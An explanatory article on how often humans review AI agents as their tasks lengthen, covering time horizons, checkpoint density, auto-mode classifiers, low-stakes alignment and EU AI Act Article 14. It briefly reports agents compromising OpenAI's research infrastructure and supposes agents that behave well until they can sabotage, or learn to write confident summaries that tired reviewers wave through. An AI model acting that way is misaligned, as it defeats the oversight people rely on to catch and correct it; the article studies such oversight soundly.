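# Longer AI agent tasks and the frequency of human review

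## Agents, task length and human checkpoints

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal, taking many actions between human messages. Researchers have not settled on a single definition, but this one, based on the programmer Simon Willison's, is common. Agents are used mainly for software so far. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled about a million agent actions from the company's customer traffic, and nearly half were for software engineering.

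Agents can finish increasingly long tasks without help, and people seem to inspect their work less often per unit. A checkpoint is a point where a person inspects an agent's work and can still correct or stop it. People who build and oversee agents disagree about how many checkpoints a long task needs and where to put them.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs surrounding software, which engineers call a scaffold or a harness, that offers it tools such as a command that opens a file or runs a program. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next output. Anthropic describes the same cycle in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. The model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats these steps until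 the task is complete. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that these phases blend together.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives a small example in which a person asks an agent to add a "like" button to a web page. The agent reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns a result, which the person checks before writing the next prompt. Everything the agent does between two human messages is one turn.

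Agents depend more on the harness for larger jobs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to add a feature to a large codebase, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. For this job, the harness supplies stored knowledge of the project and its conventions, orders the steps, validates outputs and handles failures. Developers also use the harness to set limits on the agent, including when it must stop and wait for a person.

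### What a person can do at a checkpoint

The finest-grained control is to have a person approve each action before the agent takes it. Claude Code requires this by default, though users can switch it off. A person can also review and approve the agent's plan before it changes anything. Plan approval suits the way people already divide the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to attribute the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

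Sometimes the agent stops on its own to ask the user a question. In the autonomy study, agents most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of such stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval before an action. The user may also interrupt a running agent, most often to correct it or to supply missing technical context. A person can also review the result once the agent has finished a piece of work.

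Human checkpoints differ in whether the agent has to wait for a person. In synchronous approval, the agent does nothing until a person allows the action or the plan. In asynchronous review, the agent works without waiting, and someone reads the record of its work during or after the run. Reading a log after the run can still be a checkpoint if there is something left to correct.

### The time horizon

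The usual yardstick for how long a task an agent can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, in hours a human expert would need, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it lacks reliable timings it falls back on expert estimates or on times from quality-assurance tests. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

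chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks lengthen. At t = h the chance is one half.

Despite its name, the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long agents can act autonomously, according to METR. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. They can often write in one attempt what a programmer would build up by trial and revision. In a clarification published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. He adds that people cannot necessarily delegate every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

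The misreading turns up even in research on agents. *AI Agent Autonomy*, published by jellyfishresearch, the research blog of a company that sells analytics to engineering teams, starts from METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months. It infers that by the end of 2026 agents will be able to run for up to four hours on a single task. METR's trend doesn't support that inference about running time. Measured by how long tasks take humans, Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed four hours in 2025, with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. Anthropic found that Claude Code turns at the 99.9th percentile lasted around 42 minutes at about that time. It warned against comparing the two figures directly, because METR's describes how hard a task is in an idealised setting with no human interaction, while Anthropic's is elapsed time in ordinary use.

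METR estimates that, over the long run, the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled every six to seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Three measures of length

"A long task" can therefore mean at least three things.

Human-equivalent hours are the time a human expert would take to do the work. They stay the same when a faster model arrives, which makes them the best of the three for comparing agents from different years. They are still rough, because METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would, and someone who already knows it would often need less time. Difficulty for an AI also does not rise evenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,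 re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

What counts as one task also matters. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could each do one. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This distinction matters for review because an early mistake in debugging can spoil all the later work, while a mistake in one mathematics problem doesn't affect the others.

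Runtime, the time for which an agent runs, is easy to record but hard to interpret. The same model can run at different speeds. For example, Anthropic sells a mode of one model that generates output 2.5 times faster than the regular version. Several agents working in parallel also finish the same work in less time, while waiting makes a run longer. In a small sample of very long runs, jellyfishresearch found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish, and another that repeated a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced nothing. The blog therefore separates "wall minutes", which include idle gaps, from "active minutes", in which the agent did something.

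The number of actions is a count of tool uses. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, one human prompt led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. This count doesn't depend on waiting time or processor speed, but opening a file and deploying a program to customers count equally.

### Checkpoint density

Checkpoint density is the number of checkpoints divided by the amount of work:

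checkpoint density = checkpoints / work

The frequency of human review depends on which measure of work is used as the denominator. In an invented example, suppose that an agent takes 5 hours and 400 actions to finish a task that would take a human expert 40 hours, and that a person reviews the work 4 times.

| Measure of work | Amount | Checkpoint density | One review per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent hours | 40 | 0.1 per hour | 10 hours |
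| Runtime | 5 hours | 0.8 per hour | 1.25 hours |
| Actions | 400 | 0.01 per action | 100 actions |

Checking an agent every 75 minutes is frequent supervision for the person doing it. But the agent completes about a working day's worth of human work between checks, so the oversight is similar to that of a manager who checks on an employee about once a day.

Whether oversight has gone up or down can depend on the unit. Suppose a newer model does the same task in 2 hours with 150 actions, and the person reviews it 3 times (again, invented figures). Review density has fallen by a quarter per human-equivalent hour, but it has nearly doubled per hour of runtime and exactly doubled per action. A claim that people now check agents less often therefore means little without a unit. Human-equivalent hours are usually the most useful unit for deciding whether longer tasks should have fewer reviews,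 since they track how much work can go wrong before anyone looks. Runtime matters more when the concern is whether a person can react in time.

Density is also an average, so it doesn't show how the reviews are spaced. If four reviews of the 40-hour task are evenly spaced, each unsupervised stretch (the work between one checkpoint and the next) covers 10 human-equivalent hours. If the reviews come after hours 1, 2, 3 and 40, density is the same but one stretch covers 37 hours. An error at the start of that stretch could go unnoticed until the task is over, while later work builds on it.

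### When a checkpoint counts

The number of human interventions is a poor guide to human effort, because a two-second click on "approve" and an afternoon spent reading code each count as one. METR's clarification gives a reason to expect it to become a worse guide. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work. The count is an even poorer guide to whether anyone would have caught a mistake.

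A checkpoint is effective only if the person looks at the work, can understand it, and can still change the outcome. General research on human oversight of AI identifies similar conditions. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an overseer is effective if and only if he or she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) puts this more plainly, saying that the overseer must be able to influence the system, know enough about its state and the effects of intervening, keep paying attention, and want to do the job well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also distinguishes the person from the situation. A reviewer may have the authority, skill and willingness to step in, but have no intervention available that would address the risk at that moment, or only one whose drawbacks are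 too great.

In the 40-hour task, the number of reviews that meet all the conditions can easily fall from four to one. Suppose the reviewer reads the plan carefully at the first review and corrects it. At the second, she approves without opening the files because the previous hundred actions were fine. At the third, she reads everything but cannot tell whether the change is right, because she does not know that part of the system. The fourth comes after the agent has overwritten customer records that nobody had backed up. The log contains one review per 10 human-equivalent hours, but only the first review met all the conditions, so the rate of reviews that meet them is one per 40 hours.

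Lapses like the one at the second review are examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces because it is usually right. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital infrastructure, considers this bias a bigger concern as agents become more capable. It advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the oversight still works.

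Counting approvals can also understate oversight. A user who has switched off approvals may still supervise the agent closely by watching it and interrupting when it strays. Anthropic argues on these grounds that oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and it opposes rules that would make people approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and a record of interruptions cannot show how many errors passed while nobody was watching. Still, the conditions above support the argument, since a person who watches and can act meets them better than one who clicks without reading. It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond programming. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test, compare and review it before release, whereas in some other fields checking a result takes as much expertise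 as producing it.

### The disagreement

Suppose agents move from 40-hour tasks to 80-hour ones. One view is that human checkpoints should become rarer as agents improve, so that the longer task needs no more reviews than the shorter one did, and perhaps fewer. Another is that reviews should stay at fixed points, such as after every 10 human-equivalent hours or before every release, however good the agent has become. A third is that people should decide when to review based on the risk of what the agent is about to do and its track record on similar work, rather than on task length or a fixed schedule.

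## The case for letting human checkpoints become rarer

Some people predict that human checkpoints will become rarer, and some recommend it, but making the prediction doesn't commit anyone to the recommendation. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, expects AI to be able to replace human AI researchers soon, and it wants companies to slow down. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe *AI 2027*, the group's best-known scenario, as "not a recommendation or exhortation". Anthropic, by contrast, both expects and advises people to approve fewer of its agents' actions, and it sells a product that works that way.

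### The argument

The argument starts from a shortage of human attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. At that ratio, an employee who did nothing but review would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read what their agents write. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a lower figure for the company's research staff, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Both companies build agents and use them more heavily than most, so these ratios are better read as a sign of where other workplaces may be going. Both ratios also count the time agents spend running, and would probably be higher if they counted the hours people would need to do the same work.

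Rarer checkpoints also reduce the time agents spend waiting. Under synchronous approval, a faster agent waits just as long for a person to answer. An agent that needs 5 hours of runtime for a task and waits half an hour at each of 4 reviews is idle for 2 hours out of 7. A faster model that needs only 2 hours of runtime, with the same reviews, is idle half the time. The problem is worse at night. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready for him in the morning. A single unanswered approval request at 10:30 p.m. would have prevented nearly all of that work.

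The importance of idle time is open to question, though. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the workforce report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does little harm unless somebody needs the result sooner or has to sit by the screen to keep the work moving.

Better agents should also need fewer corrections. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own employees doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Each checkpoint is worth less if the reviewer finds less to correct. But agents still need some correction. In roughly the first seven months of 2026, over half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

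Automated checks are supposed to cover the stretches between reviews. Claude Code now has an "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) checks each action and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic has made it the default, and Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Zhou had already started building a similar system for himself, which sent each pending action to a small model, approved the routine 90% automatically and passed anything sensitive to a person. An agent can also ask for clarification between scheduled reviews. Anthropic found that Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

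All this supports Anthropic's position that people should be able to intervene without approving every action. Its own staff seem to be moving that way. Wilmers and colleagues describe employees turning to "meta-work", which means monitoring agent pipelines and building tools that make agents' work visible. Engineers in an earlier Anthropic study also reported a shift towards managing AI systems.

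Anthropic's position concerns only approvals, though. The case for fewer reviews of any kind also depends on reviewers' limited attention. If a team can carry out 50 careful reviews a week and its agents' weekly output grows from 2,000 human-equivalent hours to 20,000, checkpoint density falls from one review per 40 hours to one per 400, unless the team hires more reviewers, shortens each review or gives the agents less work. People who favour rarer checkpoints expect few organisations to hire more reviewers or give their agents less work.

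### The deployment overhang

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between what agents could do alone and the smaller amount people let them do. If the gap is real, checkpoints would become rarer even if no better model came out, because people would gradually let existing models do more alone.

The main evidence is that Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, and Anthropic argues that it would have jumped with each new model release if better models alone had caused it. The company suggests that regular users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, and that the product was also improving. It infers that the models were capable of more than they were being used for.

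The smooth curve is good evidence that something besides new models was lengthening the turns, but weak evidence that the agents could handle the extra length, since it would look the same if users were pushing them beyond what they do well. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that this dip came from a rush of new users and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined office work. If so, the measure depends a good deal on who is using the product and for what.

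The size of the overhang also depends on what "handle" means. Anthropic compares its turn lengths with Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of nearly five hours, though the two are not directly comparable. Even if they were, an agent that fails half its five-hour tasks is not ready to do them unsupervised. For someone who needs 98% success, the overhang might be much smaller, or there might be none. The turn lengths come overwhelmingly from software work, so the overhang in law or medicine could be different.

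### What tenfold growth does to review

Suppose time horizons double every 3.6 months. That is faster than METR's long-run estimate of six to seven months, but recent growth has been faster than the long-run trend. A year then contains 12 / 3.6 = 3.3 doublings, and 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. If people give agents tasks in proportion to their horizons, a 40-hour task today corresponds to a 400-hour task in a year and a 4,000-hour task in two. (All of these are human-equivalent hours. Four thousand of them are about two years of one person's full-time work.)

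| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task | 40 hours | 400 hours | 4,000 hours |
| With one review per task, work between reviews | 40 hours | 400 hours | 4,000 hours |
| With one review per 4 hours, reviews per task | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The last row is the best argument for rarer checkpoints. At 15 minutes each, ten reviews take a person two and a half hours. A hundred reviews of a single task take 25 hours, more than half a working week. If the agent works eight times as fast as a person, it also has to stop every half hour. The middle row shows the drawback of reviewing less often, because the agent would do work that takes a person ten weeks before anyone looked at it.

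At METR's long-run doubling time, task length grows much more slowly, between three- and fourfold a year, so the 40-hour task becomes one of roughly 130 to 160 hours after a year. The same pressure builds up over about two years instead of one.

A simple model helps to show when a tenfold longer stretch would be reasonable. Let an agent make serious errors at a steady rate of r per human-equivalent hour, and let each error spoil all the work between it and the next review. Stopping for a review has a fixed cost, worth c hours of the agent's work. If reviews come every T hours and errors are rare, the average loss per hour of work is about

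loss = c/T + rT/2

The first term is the cost of stopping. The second is the spoiled work, since an error falls on average halfway through a stretch and so ruins T/2 hours. The loss is smallest when

T = √(2c/r)

If the horizon grows tenfold because the agent makes errors a tenth as often, the best interval between reviews grows by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If that interval was 40 hours before, it is now 126 hours, and the 400-hour task should get about three reviews, which is far fewer than a hundred but more than one.

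A single review is justified only if something else changes too, most likely the cost of agents' work. If that work also becomes ten times cheaper relative to people's time, c rises tenfold, the best interval grows by another factor of 3.2, and one review per 400 hours becomes the best choice. It may then be cheaper to throw away a bad month of agent work than to have someone watch for it. But the model counts only spoiled work, and leaves out other damage such as a deleted customer database, which costs just as much to lose when the agent is cheap to run.

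### Forecasts of longer autonomous work

Several forecasters expect agents to take on much longer work soon, but few of these predictions are about human review as such.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she put the year-end figure at over 100 hours for software tasks like those METR uses. She also suggested that once agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, manager AIs could assign pieces of a project to worker AIs, which might allow "continuous progress on projects of arbitrary scale". An AI would then do much of the checking that a human manager does now, so human checkpoints would naturally become rarer, though her prediction is about what the agents could accomplish. She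 doubts that this will fully work, because people on large projects rely on a sense of the whole that written tickets don't capture.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress down. The evidence that shifted their views most was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

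A company has reached this milestone when it would rather rely solely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI. This implies that such AIs could get research done without a person correcting them every few hours. But a company that preferred an all-AI staff to an all-human one might still want people to review the AIs. The forecasters would want at least that. They write that companies are "not on track to align" such a system, that is, to make sure it pursues the goals its developers intend, and they call for a pause or a much slower pace.

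The tenfold projection also does not show when human review will end. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method they had used to predict the automation of coding has "huge weaknesses". They do not know which time horizon would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite one would.

OpenAI is more explicit about the role of people, saying that the automated AI researcher it wants to build by March 2028 will work "under human supervision", but it doesn't say how often people will check the system. The company believes it already has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. If so, people may define tasks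 much less often, which would make a natural checkpoint rarer. At present, people at OpenAI still set research priorities, choose which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. If checkpoints become rarer, people might keep those decisions and give up most of the smaller ones. OpenAI also warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, which would make each remaining checkpoint harder to do well.

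### Tolerating fewer checks and being safe with fewer

One objection is that much of the evidence shows only what people tolerate. Users let agents run for longer, Anthropic changed a default setting, and an engineer went to bed while his agent worked. People also get used to risks that have not yet harmed them.

Interventions can also fall because users catch fewer mistakes, not because agents make fewer. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in a session and the user catches five. Later it still makes ten, but the user has grown less attentive and catches three. Interventions have fallen by 40%, about the same drop that Anthropic saw among its staff. The rising success rate makes this explanation less likely in Anthropic's case but doesn't rule it out, because Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure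 is an average over all sessions.

OpenAI's experience shows that a company can tolerate an arrangement that isn't safe. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It later restored the service with significant additional restrictions and extended its monitoring. Before the discovery, the company had presumably thought the earlier arrangement acceptable.

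The better reply to the objection is that the automated check may work better than the human checks it replaces. Anthropic says that in internal evaluations its classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers did when clicking through permission prompts. If that holds up, replacing those prompts with the classifier makes people safer, even if they agreed to it casually. This reply works for approvals of single actions, but it is much weaker for reviews of a plan or a finished piece of work, where the reviewer has to judge whether the agent is building the right thing. An agent can build the wrong thing using only harmless commands, and a classifier that looks for dangerous commands would allow all of them.

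So the case for dropping most action approvals is fairly strong, at least in software, and stronger than the case for going long stretches without any review of the work itself. The customers in Vorwerck's article, whom Anthropic chose to advertise the product, seem to make a similar distinction. Zhou's team leaves agents running overnight on problems with a clear measure of success, so the agent can check whether a change helped. Zhou also has an agent review colleagues' pull requests, but he reads each review before it goes out. At the software company Gusto, Chad Kunsman uses auto mode for most of his work but verifies every tool call by hand when an agent is working on production infrastructure.

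## The case for keeping review points fixed as tasks lengthen

Kunsman's rule of verifying every tool call on production infrastructure stays the same when the task gets longer or the agent gets better. People who favour fixed review points want more rules like it, though they disagree about what should stay fixed.

### What stays fixed

A rule can fix the amount of work between reviews, such as 10 human-equivalent hours. It can fix the stages at which a person must sign off, such as the plan and the release. Or it can reserve certain kinds of decision for people, such as any change to customer records. The difference shows when a task grows from 40 hours to 400 (these rules are invented):

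| What stays fixed | Reviews in a 40-hour task | Reviews in a 400-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| One review per 10 hours of work | 4 | 40 |
| Sign-off on the plan and the release | 2 | 2 |
| Approval of every change to customer records | One per change | One per change |

Only a rule that requires review after a set number of hours guarantees that reviews stay equally frequent as tasks lengthen. If the rule instead requires sign-off at two stages, a task that takes ten times as long gets a tenth as many reviews per hour. Someone can therefore insist on fixed stages and still accept very long unsupervised stretches.

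Nobody seems to have explicitly proposed that people should review agents after a constant amount of work, however capable the agents become. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, comes closest. He wants developers to tell a regulator which actions an agent may take and to declare an "autonomy limit", the number of actions it may take in a row before a person must step in. The limit can rise, but only gradually. In the simplest version, agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Greater capability alone would not raise the limit. Osogami, who works at IBM Research, worries about human extinction and intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy.

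Much would depend on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting only those that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, but he leaves the definition to developers. If a developer counts running a program as one action, an agent could send a thousand emails in one action.

Another way to fix the amount of work is to tie it to what the reviewer can handle. The programmer Mario Zechner, whom Willison (2026) quotes with approval, advises developers to cap the code their agents write each day "in line with your ability to actually review the code". Some agents also review their own work at a fixed threshold, though this automated check need not involve a person. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes one that must check its results before reporting if it has made 10 tool calls or worked for 5 minutes.

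Systems that require human review at fixed stages often also reserve some decisions for people. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent for a self-driving laboratory, where software plans experiments and operates the instruments. Before each series of experiments, a person approves its objective, its method, the samples the agent may choose from and a budget for the number of measurements. The agent can then run the whole series without further approval, but it can never approve a new series, exceed the budget, delete records or alter the log of its own actions. The budget matters as much as the approval because it limits how much the agent can waste before it needs a person again.

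*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing human checkpoints into an application's specification and having separate software enforce them, so that they don't depend on the agent's restraint. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines 63 public papers and documents about agents, chosen partly for their technical detail. Of these, 40 clearly showed how software controlled the agent's use of tools, but only 6 showed where the checkpoints were. Developers may have checkpoints that they don't write about, so it is hard to know how many agents have them.

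### Limiting the damage between corrections

The best argument for fixing the amount of work between reviews rests on an idea from AI alignment research. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, an AI system may behave badly for a while, but people can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. Christiano was trying to isolate a manageable part of the alignment problem rather than discuss human checkpoints, but the same reasoning applies to them.

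Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost. Let k be the latency, which is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining on an earlier decision can take effect. Then

most damage before correction = ρ × k

Christiano's formal goal is that a system's total loss relative to a perfectly aligned system grows no faster than ρk√T over T decisions. The average loss per decision then shrinks as the system makes more decisions. This goal is meaningful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

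For an agent, k is the number of decisions between reviews. Suppose no decision can cost more than $50 and a person reviews the work every 200 decisions. The agent can do at most $10,000 of damage before a competent reviewer sees it. This maximum doesn't depend on the agent's skill, although a good agent will usually do far less damage. If the task grows tenfold and still gets only one review, the maximum grows tenfold too.

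Retraining changes the model, so the model should stop making the mistake. Human review is weaker in this respect, because a reviewer who only repairs the work leaves the model unchanged, and it may repeat the mistake in the next stretch of the task. The $10,000 limit therefore holds for a whole task only if the reviewer also stops the agent or removes the cause of the mistake.

Limiting the worst case leads to a different review schedule from minimising average losses. In the simple model of spoiled work discussed earlier, an agent that makes errors a tenth as often should go about 3.2 times as long between reviews. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) allows a larger increase. In its formula, the longest expected time without human intervention is a safety margin divided by the rate at which performance drifts downwards, so an agent that drifts a tenth as fast could run ten times as long.

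Both formulas need a reliable estimate of how often things go wrong. A track record can provide one for ordinary bugs, which are frequent enough to count. It is much less useful for a failure that has never happened, or for an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave, which is one of Osogami's worries. Someone who fears sabotage therefore has a good reason to keep the interval between reviews fixed, while someone who mainly fears bugs should let it grow as the agent improves.

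The interval between reviews also has to be measured in units of work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to an imagined AI company, pieced together from real companies' public documents. It identifies a 30-minute delay in monitoring as one weak point, since that may be too long given how fast agents act. An agent that becomes twice as fast does twice as much work in the same half hour.

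Even a short interval between reviews fails when one decision can do enormous harm. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, a review ten minutes later comes too late. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software releases that nobody can undo, where a later review "can only document the result". Limiting the damage therefore requires reserving some decisions for humans as well as reviewing at intervals. Osogami would exclude inherently dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, from the agent's options.

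Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, also want people to keep some control however capable agents become. They compared the benefits and risks of five levels of agent autonomy for values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that risks to people grow as users hand over control, and found no clear benefit from full autonomy. Their main example is from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

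The example is a good argument for reserving a catastrophic decision for people who have independent evidence, but it has little bearing on how often to review an agent that is fixing a website. The definition of full autonomy is also hard to apply, because it covers systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents routinely write and run code, so whether they qualify depends on how tightly the software around them restricts them.

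Christiano warns of a different danger, that things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Each decision is then low-stakes, and every review may go smoothly. Carlucci and colleagues found that this could happen in their imagined company, where reviewers judge each code change separately and nobody clearly has the job of judging how the changes add up. Reviewing small changes more often would not help much, but occasionally reviewing the whole project might.

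### Keeping people able to review

Review does little to limit damage if the reviewer can't recognise it. The worry that automation makes people worse at supervising it long predates AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where a computer handled normal conditions and a human operator watched it and took over when something went wrong. Operators who rarely controlled the process lost the skill to do so, but they needed more skill than usual when they took over because conditions were then abnormal. Bainbridge reported a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had gained by running plants manually, and that later operators would never have the chance to gain them.

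Watching was no easier, and she cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log did not solve this, since people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Operators also needed time to learn what the process was doing. Those who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who had to take over from a computer in a hurry did not have that time.

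This complicates Anthropic's position that people mainly need to be able to intervene, because people have to notice an emergency before they can intervene. A scheduled review at least gives them a reason to look and time to catch up. But the half-hour figure may not transfer to agents, because their logs usually contain too much to read rather than too little.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue a goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. As people hand over more work, they get less practice at the skills they need to judge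 it.

They also describe how this could reinforce itself. If a company trains its models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the models will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users will then scrutinise the summaries even less.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The evidence on shortcuts is directly relevant because it comes from research on developers who supervise coding agents. Some of the evidence for declining mental skills comes from people writing essays with AI, which is a rather different activity. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi don't show it happening. People may also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and they doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents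 change.

Their remedies are mostly about how people review. Developers could have the agent finish a logical unit of work and present it all at once, or ask reviewers to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving the work, and have people regularly do their jobs without AI. None of this requires reviews at fixed intervals, and presenting work in batches would reduce the number of reviews.

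Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator. Zechner has a similar rule for programmers: write the architecture of a system by hand. The argument from skill therefore supports a fixed amount of human practice better than a fixed number of reviews, because a programmer who reads an agent's code 40 times instead of 4 still isn't writing any. The need for practice also grows as agents improve, since Bainbridge observed that the automated systems that least often need a person may need the greatest investment in training.

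### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but very little of it specifies when a person must check them. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely with a stop button or similar control.

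None of these duties sets an interval or a stage for review. A company could try to meet them with approvals, live monitoring or both. Because the article requires oversight to match the system's autonomy, it does not support reducing oversight simply because a system does more alone. But it allows the form of oversight to vary with the risk, so most of it is closer to the third view, that people should place reviews according to risk and track record.

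The exception concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This checkpoint is fixed because it applies to each match the organisation wants to act on, however accurate the system has been. The law's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person involved. It also allows the system's operator to be one of the two people.

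The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though these are some of the most obvious uses for the technology.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the rules for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. An agent doing ordinary programming probably falls into neither group, so the article will have little direct effect on the software work from which most of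 the evidence about long tasks comes.

### When a required check becomes a formality

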